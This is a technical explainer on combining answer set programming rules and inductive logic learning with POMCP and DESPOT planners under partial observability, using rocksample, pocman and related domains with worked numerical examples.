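# Logical rules and Monte Carlo planning under partial observability: building the hybrid and judging what it explains

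## Background: planning by simulation and reasoning with rules

Monte Carlo planning under partial observability is a family of methods for choosing actions when an agent cannot see the full state of its world. A rover may have a map of nearby rocks but no record of which ones are scientifically valuable, and a robot may have only a rough reading of its own battery. Before each move, the planner simulates many possible futures from many possible current states, averages the results for each action and picks the action with the highest average. This works on problems far too large to solve exactly, but the average is almost the only explanation available for the choice.

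Researchers, many of them at the University of Verona, have combined such planners with logical rules, which are short statements such as "sample a rock if it is valuable with probability above 60%". People write some of these rules, and a learning program extracts others from records of the planner's decisions. The rules can steer the search, forbid certain actions, or describe in readable form what the planner tends to do. Simulation-based planning and logic programming developed separately, so this section introduces each separately.

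### Hidden states and beliefs

The usual model for these problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The survey *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2014; first published in 2008) defines it by six parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a set of observations $Z$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ for the probability that action $a$ turns state $s$ into $s'$, an observation function $O(s',a,z)$ for the probability of observing $z$ in $s'$ after action $a$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. The agent can't see the state directly. After each action, the state changes and the agent receives a reward and an observation that reveals only part of what happened. It aims to maximise the expected discounted return, $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a common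 choice, a reward 90 steps away is weighted at about 1% of an immediate one.

Because the state is hidden, the agent has to choose actions based on its history, which is everything it has done and observed so far. Histories grow without limit, so planners usually summarise them in a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states. An agent that acts on its belief can do as well as one that remembers the whole history. A policy is then a function from beliefs to actions.

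Rocksample is the standard test problem in this field. Smith and Simmons designed it as a model of a rover exploring for science in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (2012, first presented in 2004). The rover moves one cell at a time on an $n \times n$ grid that holds $k$ rocks. It knows its own position and the positions of the rocks, but it cannot see whether each rock is good or bad. It can sample the rock it stands on, which earns a reward if the rock is good and incurs a penalty if it is bad, or leave by the right-hand edge for a reward. It can also check any rock from a distance with a sensor that becomes less reliable as the distance increases.

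Suppose the rover gives a rock a 50% chance of being good and checks it from a distance at which the sensor is right 80% of the time. The reading comes back "good". Bayes' rule gives the new belief $b'$ from the old belief $b$:

$$b'(s') = \eta \, O(s',a,z) \sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\, b(s)$$

The sum updates the old belief for the effect of the action, $O$ weights each state by how likely it was to produce this observation, and $\eta$ rescales the result so that the probabilities add to 1. Checking a rock does not change it, so here the sum returns the old 50%. A good rock produces this reading with probability 0.8, which contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. A bad rock produces it with probability 0.2, which contributes 0.10. Dividing 0.40 by the total of 0.50 gives an 80% belief that the rock is good. Another "good" reading of the same quality would raise the belief to 94%, while a "bad" one would return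 it to 50%.

Rocksample has been used for two decades, and *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) still treats it as a standard benchmark. The paper's version penalizes the rover for every move, while ordinary moves carry no penalty in the original, so scores from different papers are often not comparable.

The work on rules also uses two other domains. One is pocman, a partially observable version of the video game Pac-Man, in which the agent moves through a maze eating food pellets while ghosts roam out of view. The original has four ghosts in a 17 × 19 maze, and the agent receives ten bits of observation per step: whether a ghost is in view in each of four directions, whether one is audible nearby, whether there is a wall on each of four sides, and whether food is close enough to smell. *Learning Logic Specifications for Policy Guidance in POMDPs* (Meli,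 Castellini and Farinelli, 2024) uses a variant with adjustable difficulty. Its ghosts wander at random but may start chasing the agent when they come within two cells of it. The agent senses ghosts and food at the same range, and for each cell it keeps one probability that a ghost is there and another that food is there.

The battery domain, from *Learning Logic Specifications for Soft Policy Guidance in POMCP* (Mazzi, Meli and colleagues, 2023), is simpler. An agent moves along a path towards a target, and each move may drain its battery by a level. It can recharge at stations whose positions it knows, but it loses reward for recharging and loses more for running flat. The hidden part of the state is the battery's charge, which the agent can measure only with a noisy sensor, so its belief is a distribution over charge levels. Meli and colleagues later replaced this domain with pocman, which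 is better known and much harder because a run can take up to about 85 steps and the planner has to look far ahead. Rocksample is hard for a different reason, which is that each additional rock adds a check action and so gives the planner more options to compare.

### Why planners sample

A belief about one rock is a single number, but a belief about eight rocks covers 256 combinations of good and bad. The rover can be in any of 49 cells on a 7 × 7 grid, so rocksample with eight rocks has 12,544 states. With fifteen rocks on a 15 × 15 grid it has more than seven million, and pocman has roughly $10^{56}$. An exact belief update can take time proportional to the square of the number of states, which rules it out for the larger problems.

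Looking ahead also takes a lot of computation. A complete tree over $D$ steps branches on every action and every observation, so it has on the order of $|A|^D|Z|^D$ nodes. The eight-rock problem has 13 actions and 3 observations, which gives about 90 million nodes for five steps. Ross et al. point out that solving POMDPs exactly is PSPACE-complete for a fixed horizon (no efficient general method is known for this class of problems) and undecidable for an unlimited one.

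Online planners avoid most of this work by planning only for the agent's current belief instead of computing a full policy. They execute one action, receive an observation and plan again. POMCP and DESPOT, the two planners most relevant to what follows, also use random samples instead of exhaustive enumeration.

### One step of POMCP

In 2010, Silver and Veness introduced Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning (POMCP) in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, extending Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) to problems with hidden states. MCTS had already done well at games such as Go, where both players see the whole board. It simulates many futures and records their results in a tree, which grows fastest where the results look promising.

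POMCP represents the belief as a collection of particles, each one a possible state. If the rock is good in 800 of 1,000 particles, the belief that it is good is 80%. To begin a simulation, the planner draws one particle at random and treats it as the true state for the length of that simulation. A simulator then takes the state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward. The planner needs only these outputs, so it can treat the simulator as a black box and doesn't need a table of probabilities.

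The nodes of the tree stand for histories, and as long as the simulation stays inside the tree the planner picks actions by a formula called UCT. At history $h$ it takes the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$V(ha) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(ha)}}$$

Here $ha$ is the history $h$ followed by action $a$, and $V(ha)$ is the average return of the simulations that took $a$ at that point. $N(h)$ is the number of simulations that have passed through $h$, and $N(ha)$ is how many of those took $a$. The square root term is a bonus for actions tried less often. It shrinks each time the planner tries $a$ and grows slowly while the planner tries other actions. The constant $c$ sets the size of the bonus relative to the returns, and Silver and Veness set it to the difference between the highest and lowest returns in trial runs.

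In a small example from their paper, one action was chosen in six of nine simulations, with an average return of 2, and the other in three, with an average of −1. The square roots are about 0.61 and 0.86, so the second action would get the next simulation only if $c$ were larger than about 12.

Each observation from the simulator determines which branch the simulation follows next. Eventually the simulation reaches a history that the tree does not contain. The planner adds one node there and finishes the simulation with a rollout, in which it follows a simple default policy, often just random actions, until discounting makes any further reward negligible. It then backs up the result by adding one to the visit count at every node along the path and moving the average there towards the new return $R$ by $(R - V(ha))/N(ha)$. Silver and Veness could run hundreds of thousands of simulations a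 second.

When time is up, the agent executes the action with the highest average $V(ha)$, ignoring the bonus, and receives a real observation. The node for that action and observation becomes the root of the next search, and the planner discards the rest of the tree because those histories can no longer happen.

The planner must also update its belief after a real observation, and it can use particles to approximate Bayes' rule. Suppose the rover has 500 particles in which the rock is good and 500 in which it is bad, and its sensor reads "good". The planner simulates the check on each particle and keeps the particle only if the simulated reading matches the real one. About 400 good-rock particles and 100 bad-rock ones remain, which gives the same 80% chance of a good rock as before. In practice the planner keeps drawing until it has a full set of matching particles. Over a long run it can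 still end up with very few distinct states that fit the history, so it may add altered copies of the ones it has. In pocman, for instance, Silver and Veness moved one or two ghosts to random places and kept the result if it agreed with the last observation.

Given a correct belief and a suitable $c$, the values in the tree converge to the optimal ones as simulations accumulate, but the guarantee sets no practical limit on how many simulations this takes. Silver and Veness got their better results by giving the planner preferred actions for each domain, written as rules in program code rather than in logic. In rocksample, for example, the rules favoured sampling a rock with more "good" readings than "bad" ones, and heading east if every remaining rock had more "bad" readings. In pocman, average undiscounted return was 260 without this knowledge and over 300 with it.

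### DESPOT: fixed scenarios and two bounds

*DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016), short for Determinized Sparse Partially Observable Tree, takes a different approach to sampling by fixing all the randomness in advance. The planner draws $K$ scenarios (500 in most of the experiments), each consisting of a starting state drawn from the belief and a stream of random numbers, one for each future step. Within a scenario, any sequence of actions has exactly one outcome. The planner then builds a tree that includes every action but only the observations that arise in at least one scenario, which cuts the tree's size from the order of $|A|^D|Z|^D$ to $|A|^D K$.

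DESPOT keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of each node in this tree. The lower bound is the average return of a default policy simulated under the scenarios. The agent should not do worse than this, because it can always fall back on that policy. One option for the upper bound is the return the agent could get if it could see the state from now on. The search follows the action with the highest upper bound, then the observation whose gap between bounds contributes most to the uncertainty at the root, and tightens both bounds on the way back. It stops when the gap at the root is small enough or time runs out. Because a plan can fit 500 particular scenarios too closely, DESPOT also subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the plan.

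With one second of planning per step, DESPOT scored 18.64 on the fifteen-rock problem and POMCP scored 12.23. Some of that difference may come from the set-up, since Silver and Veness had reported 15.32 for POMCP on the same problem. Bridge Crossing gives a cleaner comparison. Ye and his co-authors built this ten-state problem to expose UCT's known tendency to settle too early on an action that looks good. DESPOT scored −7.40 on it, the same as a planner that computes its policy offline, while POMCP scored −20.00.

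Meli and colleagues consider DESPOT's need for good task-specific heuristics a major limitation. The rocksample results suggest that the need is less strict than it sounds, at least for the lower bound. The default policy in those experiments was to keep moving east, which is weaker than the one POMCP used. The upper bound, however, came from solving the fully observable version of the problem, which helps considerably.

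### Why the chosen action is hard to explain

Suppose the rover moves east and somebody asks why. The planner has only an average value for each action over its simulations, and east's was slightly higher than north's. Veronese, Meli and Farinelli (2025), in *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time*, ran POMCP with 32,768 simulations when collecting example decisions, so each average can summarise thousands of futures. Some of these futures start from a particle in which the nearest rock is good and others from one in which it is bad, and all of them include whatever the rollout policy did after the simulation left the tree. The average doesn't show whether east scored higher because of a promising rock in that direction or because the exit lies there.

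POMCP's decisions are hard to explain because each one depends on many simulated futures together. Anyone can print the search tree and follow a single simulation, but even the most-visited branch shows only one way things might go. There is also no stored policy to inspect beforehand, since POMCP computes an action only for the current belief and then discards most of its intermediate results. Mazzi and colleagues call its policies black-box for this reason, and argue that the opacity reduces safety and trust. Logical rules are attractive here because a person can read one, disagree with it and change it.

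### Rules and answer sets

Answer set programming, or ASP, is a language for writing such rules down. A person supplies facts and rules, and a program called a solver works out which sets of statements are consistent with them. The basic statements are atoms. In rocksample, `guess(1,70)` means that rock 1 is good with a probability of about 70%, and `sample(1)` stands for the action of sampling it. Capital letters are variables. Both Verona papers use the following rule as an example:

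```
sample(R) :- guess(R,V), V > 60.
```

The head of the rule is to the left of `:-` and the body is to the right. The symbol `:-` reads as "if" and the comma as "and", so the rule means that the agent can sample rock R if it gives R a probability V of being good and V is above 60.

To apply the rule, the solver first grounds it, which means replacing the variables with actual values. Say the belief contains two rocks, `guess(1,50)` and `guess(2,70)`. Grounding gives

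```
sample(1) :- guess(1,50), 50 > 60.
sample(2) :- guess(2,70), 70 > 60.
```

The comparison fails for rock 1 and holds for rock 2, so the solver derives only `sample(2)`. The answer set is `{guess(1,50), guess(2,70), sample(2)}`. It leaves out `sample(1)` because an answer set is minimal and contains only what the facts and rules support. No rule forbids sampling rock 1. If the rover checks rock 1 with the 80% sensor and gets a "good" reading, `guess(1,50)` becomes `guess(1,80)`, and the solver adds `sample(1)` to the answer set.

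Even a rule this small depends on design choices. Mazzi and colleagues express probabilities in steps of ten, whereas the later paper by Meli and colleagues uses single percentage points. Rounded to the nearest ten, a belief of 64% becomes `guess(1,60)` and fails the test, though 64 is above 60. The rule also has no condition on the rover's position, even though a rover cannot sample a rock on the far side of the grid. An author could add one with an atom such as `dist(R,D)`, where D is the distance to rock R.

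Sometimes more than one option qualifies and the agent can take only one. ASP handles this with a choice rule:

```
0 {check(R) : guess(R,V), V > 60} 1.
```

It lets the solver select at most one of the rocks that pass the test. If rock 0 is at 100% and rock 1 at 90%, there are three answer sets: one with `check(0)`, one with `check(1)` and one with neither. A weak constraint then ranks them.

```
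:~ check(R), guess(R,V). [-V@1, R, V]
```

This weak constraint gives checking a rock a weight of −V. The solver minimizes the total weight, so it prefers rock 0 (−100) to rock 1 (−90), and either of them to doing nothing. The `@1` is a priority level, which matters only when a program has several weak constraints.

### Learning rules from examples

Inductive logic programming (ILP) reverses this process. It starts from examples of the conclusions and searches for rules that would produce them. An ILP problem has three inputs. The background knowledge $B$ is what is already known, such as the range of values a variable can take. The search space $S_M$ is the set of all rules the learner may consider. The examples $E$ are the cases the learner has to account for. The learner looks for a hypothesis $H$, a set of rules from $S_M$, such that $B$ and $H$ together entail the examples. ILASP, the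 ILP system in the Verona work, learns answer set programs and favours the shortest hypothesis. It can also leave some examples unexplained, which is useful when the examples come from a planner that relies on random sampling.

Suppose that in one recorded decision, with rock 1 at 50% and rock 2 at 70%, the planner sampled rock 2 but not rock 1. Suppose also that the search space contains rules of the form "sample R if V is above some threshold", with thresholds in steps of ten. A threshold of 40 would wrongly suggest rock 1 as well, and a threshold of 70 would exclude rock 2. Thresholds of 50 and 60 both fit, and the learner can't choose between them from this example alone. If another record shows the planner passing over a rock at 60%, only the threshold of 60 still fits.

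## Deciding what the rules should do in the planner

The rule `sample(R) :- guess(R,V), V > 60.` derives an action from a belief, but it doesn't specify how a planner should use that action. The planner could consider only that action, add reward for following the rule, or simulate that action more often. Some systems use logic before the search begins, to choose a subgoal or work out which states are possible. The choice matters most when a rule is wrong, because only some of these uses let the planner discover the mistake.

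Logic can also be used for all of the planning. Saad (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, translates a whole POMDP into a probabilistic logic program whose answer sets correspond to possible courses of events, each with its value. In his example, an agent has to open one of two doors, one of which hides a tiger. The agent can listen first, which correctly locates the tiger 85% of the time. The program for this example is small, but larger problems bring back the growth that sampling is meant to avoid. The systems below keep a numerical planner or learner and use logic for a smaller part of the task.

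### Setting up a smaller problem

A robot fetching a textbook from somewhere in an office building faces a very large POMDP. *REBA* (Sridharan, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) splits the problem into two levels. A designer describes the building in ASP at the level of rooms, and includes defaults such as "textbooks are usually in the main library, and otherwise in the auxiliary library". The solver uses this description to produce a plan of abstract steps: go to the main library, grasp the book, return to the office, put it down.

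For each step, REBA then builds a POMDP that contains only what the step involves. For grasping the book, for instance, the state includes the robot's cell in the library, the book's cell and whether the robot is holding the book. In the worked example, the reward is 100 for finishing with the book in hand, −100 for finishing without it and −1 for every other action. A second planner computes a policy for this small problem, and the robot follows it until one state is probable enough (0.8, say) or the search looks hopeless. These local problems are POMDPs with noisy observations, although both Verona papers describe them as Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the agent sees the full state.

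Suppose the robot searches the whole main library and doesn't find the book. REBA records that the book is not there, which contradicts the default. Special rules in the logic program let the solver drop a default when it has to, and the next plan sends the robot to the auxiliary library. The robot has made one wasted trip because of the wrong default. Sridharan and colleagues also tried writing the default as a starting probability in a single POMDP. When the object was never in its default place, a higher probability led to more actions and fewer successes. When the probabilities matched the true locations, the single POMDP performed almost as well as REBA, but good probabilities are hard to obtain.

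A less visible risk is that the logical level treats a statement as certain once its probability is high enough, for example above 0.9. With five such statements, each 90% probable given that the earlier ones are true, the chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%. A later observation may expose the error, but until then the logical planner relies on a false statement. Even so, the approach did well in 15 paired trials with real robots in a university building, where a planner that used only POMDPs took 1.64 times as long as Sridharan and colleagues' system to move objects to their destinations.

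*CORPP* (Zhang and Stone, 2015) uses logic to determine which states the POMDP contains and how probable each one is at the start. It is often grouped with REBA, although its logic doesn't choose subgoals. The robot takes shopping requests by asking questions, and its speech recognition is unreliable. Each request consists of an item, a room and a person. Hand-written ASP rules exclude people who are not authorised to order, and hand-set probabilities specify, for example, that a morning request is for coffee 80% of the time. In simulation, the rules alone cut the possible requests from 40 to 24. The average cost of identifying a request fell from about 14.3 to 10.5, and the robot still got more than 90% of requests right.

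The savings can be much larger. Binghamton University reports that a successor system, iCORPP, had an MDP with 60 states, whereas listing every combination of attributes would have given more than $2^{69}$ states.

Zhang and Stone also tested wrong knowledge by always giving the system the wrong time of day. Accuracy fell sharply when the penalty for a wrong delivery was small. With a large penalty, the robot asked more questions before acting and recovered much of the lost accuracy. However, the time of day only shifts probabilities, and the test did not cover errors that remove a possible state entirely. For example, one of the logical rules treats a student as unregistered if the database has no record of registration, and unregistered students can't order. If a registered student's record is missing, the POMDP has no state for that student's request, so the robot can't identify the request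 however many questions it asks.

### Limiting actions and adding reward

DARLING applies logic to the actions themselves. Leonetti, Iocchi and Stone (2016) describe it in *A Synthesis of Automated Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Efficient, Robust Decision-Making*. It combines ASP with reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trying actions in the real world and recording the results. The underlying model is an MDP, so the agent sees the full state. A designer describes the domain in ASP without probabilities or action costs, the solver finds plans that would work under that description, and the robot explores only the actions these plans allow. A service robot in an office building often failed with planning alone, and with learning alone it often could not finish its tasks in a reasonable time. With both, it quickly learned to carry out all of them.

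If the description wrongly rules out an action, the robot never tries it, so experience can't correct the omission. For this reason Leonetti and colleagues write optimistic defaults, such as this one about doors:

```
open(D) :- door(D), not -open(D).
```

Here `-open(D)` states that door D is not open, and `not` means that the solver cannot derive what follows it. The rule therefore assumes that a door is open unless there is evidence that it isn't. A robot that wrongly believes a door is open will go there, find out and learn another route, but one that wrongly believes it is closed may never discover the shortcut. Later work in POMCP uses a related restriction, the shield, to keep the planner away from unacceptable actions.

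A designer can also reward the agent for satisfying a rule instead of removing actions. Temporal logic suits this because its formulas describe the order of events, such as "after the second sample, take no more samples before leaving". A program can turn such a formula into a finite automaton, which tracks how much of the requirement the run has met so far, and the agent earns extra reward when the run satisfies the formula. Mazzi and colleagues cite De Giacomo and colleagues (2019, 2020) for this use of temporal logic, and describe the later work as learning its formulas from an expert's runs. The problems in this work were fully observable. Meli and colleagues object that rewards built from learned formulas depend heavily on the quality of the formulas and of the examples used to learn them.

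A wrong formula changes the objective, so even an agent that plans perfectly will pursue the wrong thing. The one safe way to add reward is to give an extra $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for moving from state $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any score the designer gives to states that is zero at the end of a run. Over a complete run, the discounted extra rewards cancel to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. This total is the same for every policy that starts there, so it doesn't change how the policies rank, whereas an ordinary bonus for obeying a rule can.

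### Computing rollouts from action descriptions

POMCP's random rollouts work poorly when reward arrives only at a distant goal, because a random walk seldom gets there. The usual remedy is to write a rollout policy by hand for each domain. Blumenthal and Shani (2023), in *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning*, compute one automatically from logical descriptions of what must be true before each action and what the action makes true or false. A person still has to write these descriptions, but doesn't have to specify which action to take.

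The computation simplifies the problem by treating every fact as permanent once it becomes true. For example, a robot in an office may have to bring a cup there from the kitchen. After one step the robot is in the kitchen but also still counts as being in the office. After two steps it holds the cup, and after three it can put the cup down in the office without walking back. The estimate is therefore three steps, although the real plan takes four. If the goal consists of several facts, the method adds up the step numbers at which each first becomes true. The rollout then uses these estimates to choose actions that appear to bring the goal closer.

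Within a single particle, the cup's position is known, so looking for it seems useless. Blumenthal and Shani's second heuristic therefore tracks a set of particles. An action is possible only if its preconditions hold in every remaining particle, and a sensing action removes the particles that are inconsistent with the simulated reading. Looking for the cup is then useful because it can make further actions possible.

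The second heuristic, which uses the set of particles, helped most in the Wumpus problem, where an agent crosses a grid with hidden monsters and pits that it can detect only from neighbouring cells. On a 5 × 5 grid with 500 simulations per decision, the agent took an average of 56.1 steps with random rollouts, 33.7 with the single-state heuristic and 22.1 with the set of particles. In a medical problem, where the agent tests for one illness after another and then treats the patient, random rollouts did best, averaging 6.3 steps against 7.25 and 7.45 for the two heuristics. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so the small gaps may be noise, and Blumenthal and Shani had expected the heuristics to have a larger advantage over random rollouts. The heuristics also often saved time, because a random rollout needs very little computation per step but can take many steps to finish. In one problem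 with doors, a decision took 6.6 seconds with random rollouts and 0.4 with the single-state heuristic.

A misleading heuristic wastes simulations by making poor branches look good. In the original POMCP this effect fades as the tree grows, but Blumenthal and Shani stop their tree at a fixed depth, so the values beyond that depth always depend on the rollouts. An error in an action description does more damage, because the simulator uses the same description and so repeats the error in every simulation. The method as it stands also doesn't fit Rocksample, because it counts the steps to a fixed goal, while the rover can collect more or less reward before it leaves.

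### One rocksample rule in three roles

Mazzi et al. and Meli et al. chose the least binding role, in which rules make POMCP more likely to simulate certain actions but do not exclude any. The table compares this role with the others.

| Job for the logic | Work | Observability | Who supplies the logic | Likely cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose subgoals | Sridharan and colleagues | Partial | Designer | A wasted trip, then a new plan |
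| Choose states and starting belief | Zhang and Stone | Partial | Designer | Extra questions, or a missing state |
| Limit the actions | Leonetti and colleagues | Full | Designer | A lost option |
| Add reward | De Giacomo and colleagues | Full | User, or a program learning from an expert's runs | A distorted objective |
| Guide rollouts | Blumenthal and Shani | Partial | Designer describes actions, a program derives the heuristic | Wasted simulations |
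| Suggest actions | Mazzi and colleagues; Meli and colleagues | Partial | User defines features, a program learns the rules | Wasted simulations |

The last three kinds of error in the "limit", "reward" and "suggest" rows are easiest to compare on a single rule. Take "leave once a quarter of the rocks are sampled", which could look like this in ASP, with P as the percentage of rocks sampled so far:

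```
exit :- sampled(P), P >= 25.
```

Suppose there are eight rocks and the rover has just sampled its second. Leaving takes four moves east. The cell to the north holds another rock, which the rover believes is good with probability 90%. In Meli and colleagues' version of rocksample, sampling a good rock earns 10, sampling a bad one loses 10 and leaving earns 10. With a discount factor of 0.95, and the first action undiscounted, leaving at once is worth $10 \times 0.95^3$, or about 8.6. Going north to sample the rock first earns an expected 8, discounted by one step, and delays the exit by two steps, so the detour is worth $8 \times 0.95 + 10 \times 0.95^5$, or about 15.3. The rule is wrong here, since following it lowers the expected return by about 6.8.

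If the rule bans staying, it removes twelve of the rover's thirteen actions and leaves only the move east, so the rover loses the 6.8 however long it plans. If the remaining rocks had all looked bad, the same ban would have been very useful, because the planner would have had nothing left to simulate.

If a rule is added as a reward, its effect depends on the size of the bonus and the exact wording of the rule. If the rover receives an extra 10 for leaving with no samples beyond the second, leaving at once is worth 17.1, which is more than the detour is worth. Running more simulations then only makes the planner more likely to choose wrongly. A bonus of 5 would raise the value of leaving to just 12.9, and the rover would still go north. If the rover received the bonus for any exit after the second sample, the bonus would have to exceed about 80 to change the decision. A designer can't tell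 which of these bonuses is harmless without knowing roughly what the alternatives are worth.

When the rule is a suggestion, it sends more of the early simulations east, but some still go north. With enough simulations, the averages approach 8.6 and 15.3 and the rover takes the detour. However, the planner spends some simulations on the worse action, and if it has very little time, the rover may still leave too early. When the rule is right, a suggestion saves fewer simulations than a ban.

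### What an expert can write

Hand-written logic needs no training data, works from the first run and is easy to correct when somebody spots a mistake. People also know many useful facts about a domain, such as where a library keeps its textbooks or who may place an order. But Meli and colleagues argue that users often can't supply the logic even in fairly simple domains, because the rules express knowledge about the policy and nobody knows the policy yet. This objection is strong against bans and suggestions, which are rules about what to do, but much weaker against REBA, CORPP or Blumenthal and Shani's action descriptions, which mostly require facts about the world. Experts do sometimes write good policy rules, as Silver and Veness did for rocksample and pocman, but those are small test problems that researchers understand well.

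The rover's detour shows why such rules are hard to write. The detour to a rock one cell north is worthwhile if the rock is good with probability above 54%, but this threshold rises to 65% at five cells and 81% at ten. These figures ignore the other rocks and the option of checking again, and they would change with the discount factor or the rewards. An expert could easily say that the decision depends on the probability, the distance and perhaps the number of rocks already sampled, but few could give the right cut-offs, such as a probability of 60% or a quarter of the rocks sampled.

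The rules are worth learning because a person doesn't need to know how to act well to set up the learning. The relevant quantities usually appear in the problem's definition, as distance does in rocksample, so a person can list them and a learning program can look for the cut-offs in decisions the planner has already made. The learned rules may still be wrong, since the planner makes mistakes. Meli and colleagues use them as suggestions, not as rewards or hard constraints, partly to limit the damage from bad ones.

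## Learning rules from a planner's past decisions

Learning rules from solved problems predates POMCP. In *Inductive Policy Selection for First-Order MDPs* (2013, first presented in 2002), Yoon, Fern and Givan used an existing planner to solve small instances of a problem and learned a policy from the solutions. The policy consisted of lists of rules about kinds of objects, so it still applied to instances with many more objects. *Exploiting First-Order Regression in Inductive Policy Selection* (2012) describes a similar attempt that began with a general ILP tool, which built a decision tree from noisy examples. In both cases the agent could see the full state.

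Mazzi et al. and Meli et al. adapt the idea to an agent that has only a belief about the state. They run POMCP on small problems, record the belief and the chosen action at every step, translate both into atoms and give the result to ILASP. A person still has to choose the atoms and limit the length of the rules.

### Turning a belief into atoms

Meli and colleagues explain the procedure on a 2 × 2 grid with two rocks. The rover starts at (1,1), with rock 1 directly north of it at (1,2) and rock 2 diagonally opposite at (2,2). POMCP holds 100 particles, and each rock is good in 50 of them. The feature map turns this belief into nine atoms:

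```
guess(1,50)   dist(1,1)   delta_x(1,0)   delta_y(1,1)
guess(2,50)   dist(2,2)   delta_x(2,1)   delta_y(2,1)
num_sampled(0)
```

Here `dist` is the number of moves between the rover and a rock, `delta_x` and `delta_y` are the eastward and northward parts of that distance, and `num_sampled` is the percentage of rocks already sampled. After the rover samples rock 1, the atom `sampled(1)` also appears. The 2023 version also had atoms for the closest rock and the most promising rock. The 2024 version drops both because they don't come directly from the problem's definition.

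The translation loses some information because Mazzi and colleagues round percentages down to a multiple of ten, so `guess(1,60)` stands for anything from 60% to just under 70%. They chose this step size by trial and warn that a smaller one could slow the solver in large domains.

The atoms also describe each rock separately. Suppose the rover knows that exactly one of the two rocks is good. Half of the particles have only rock 1 good and half have only rock 2 good, but the map still produces `guess(1,50)` and `guess(2,50)`. One reliable check would reveal the value of both rocks, but no rule written in these atoms can take that into account. Standard rocksample avoids this problem because the values of its rocks are independent. In pocman, a ghost that is probably to the north is probably not to the east, and separate probabilities for each direction leave out that dependence.

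The number of earlier checks is missing too. With the 80% sensor, two "good" readings lead to a belief of 94%, and so do three "good" readings and one "bad" one. An agent can in principle act optimally on its belief alone, but without the count ILASP can't reproduce the hand-written rocksample rules, which suggest checking a rock only if the rover has checked it fewer than five times. Meli and colleagues note that a condition like this would need temporal logic.

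Both papers also add the atom `target(R)`, which means that rock R is the next one the rover will sample, because ILASP can't invent concepts. The label comes from looking ahead in the trace. For example, if the rover sampled rock 3 at step 9, rock 3 counts as its target at every step since the previous sample. This makes the rules much shorter. But POMCP doesn't store a target, and the rover may have headed for one rock and changed course after a bad reading, so the labelled target may have played no part in the decision.

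### One decision as several examples

In the first step on the small grid, the planner checks rock 1. ILASP receives this decision as a context-dependent partial interpretation, which has the form $\langle\langle e^{inc}, e^{exc}\rangle, C\rangle$. The included set $e^{inc}$ holds the action taken, the excluded set $e^{exc}$ holds alternatives not taken, and the context $C$ holds the atoms that describe the situation. With $C_1$ for the nine atoms above, the example is

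$$\langle\langle \{\text{check}(1)\}, \{\text{check}(2)\}\rangle, C_1\rangle$$

The same step also provides an example for each kind of action that the planner did not take. These examples have an empty included set, as in $\langle\langle \emptyset, \{\text{east}\}\rangle, C_1\rangle$, and ILASP uses them to learn when an action is inappropriate.

Suppose the check raises the belief in rock 1 to 80%, and the rover then moves north and samples the rock. The three steps give the following examples for learning when to check and when to sample:

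| Step | Situation | Action taken | Example for `check` | Example for `sample` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both rocks at 50%, rock 1 one cell north | `check(1)` | Include `check(1)`, exclude `check(2)` | Exclude both |
| 2 | Rock 1 at 80%, still one cell north | `north` | Exclude both | Exclude both |
| 3 | Rock 1 at 80%, rover on its cell | `sample(1)` | Exclude both | Include `sample(1)`, exclude `sample(2)` |

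This treats every action the planner didn't choose as wrong, which is often too strict. If a target lies two cells east and two cells north, east and north are equally good first moves. The planner can take only one, and the other becomes a counterexample. POMCP's averages would show that the two were nearly tied, but the traces record only the chosen action.

### What ILASP looks for

A hypothesis $H$ covers an example if the background knowledge $B$, the rules in $H$ and the context $C$ together have at least one answer set $A$ with

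$$e^{inc} \subseteq A \quad \text{and} \quad e^{exc} \cap A = \emptyset$$

The rules must allow the action the planner took without also producing any of the excluded ones. Veronese and colleagues print a weaker second condition, under which $A$ may contain some of the excluded atoms but not all of them. Mazzi and colleagues explain the aim in the stricter sense used here. Both papers' formal definitions require $H$ to cover every example, but in practice ILASP can leave some uncovered, and it reports how many.

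The phrase "at least one answer set" matters when several actions qualify. Take this rule:

```
check(R) :- guess(R,V), V <= 50.
```

In step 1 it derives both `check(1)` and `check(2)`, so it fails to cover the example, which excludes `check(2)`. A choice rule with the same condition does cover it, because one of its answer sets contains `check(1)` alone:

```
0 {check(R) : guess(R,V), V <= 50} 2.
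```

To define the search space, a person lists the atoms that may appear in the head and body of a rule and sets a maximum length. Every head is an action (or `target`), and every body is a combination of features and comparisons such as `D >= 1`. Meli and colleagues remove candidates that include a number without comparing it to anything, such as `east :- dist(R,D).`, which would suggest moving east at any distance from any rock.

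A hypothesis can combine any of the remaining candidates, so there are too many combinations to try them all. ILASP proposes a hypothesis, finds an example that the hypothesis fails to cover, works out a constraint that excludes other hypotheses with the same fault, and tries again.

Because ILASP favours the shortest hypothesis, it learns this rule for sampling from the three steps above:

```
sample(R) :- dist(R,D), D <= 0.
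```

Under this rule, the rover should sample any rock it stands on, whatever the probability that the rock is good. The rule is poor in general, but it covers all three examples because the rover stood on a rock only once and sampled it. ILASP adds a condition on the probability only when the examples include a rover standing on a doubtful rock and not sampling it. Short rules are easier to read, but they can leave out conditions that the training runs never tested.

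Meli and colleagues also make the learning faster by running ILASP separately for each action. They could have linked each action to the previous one, with a rule such as "move north after a check", but this would require atoms with time steps and a larger search space. Their argument is that an action leaves its mark on the features. The check in step 1 raised `guess(1,50)` to `guess(1,80)`, so a rule for moving north can depend on the 80% and ignore the check itself:

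```
north :- guess(R,V), V >= 80, delta_y(R,D), D >= 1.
```

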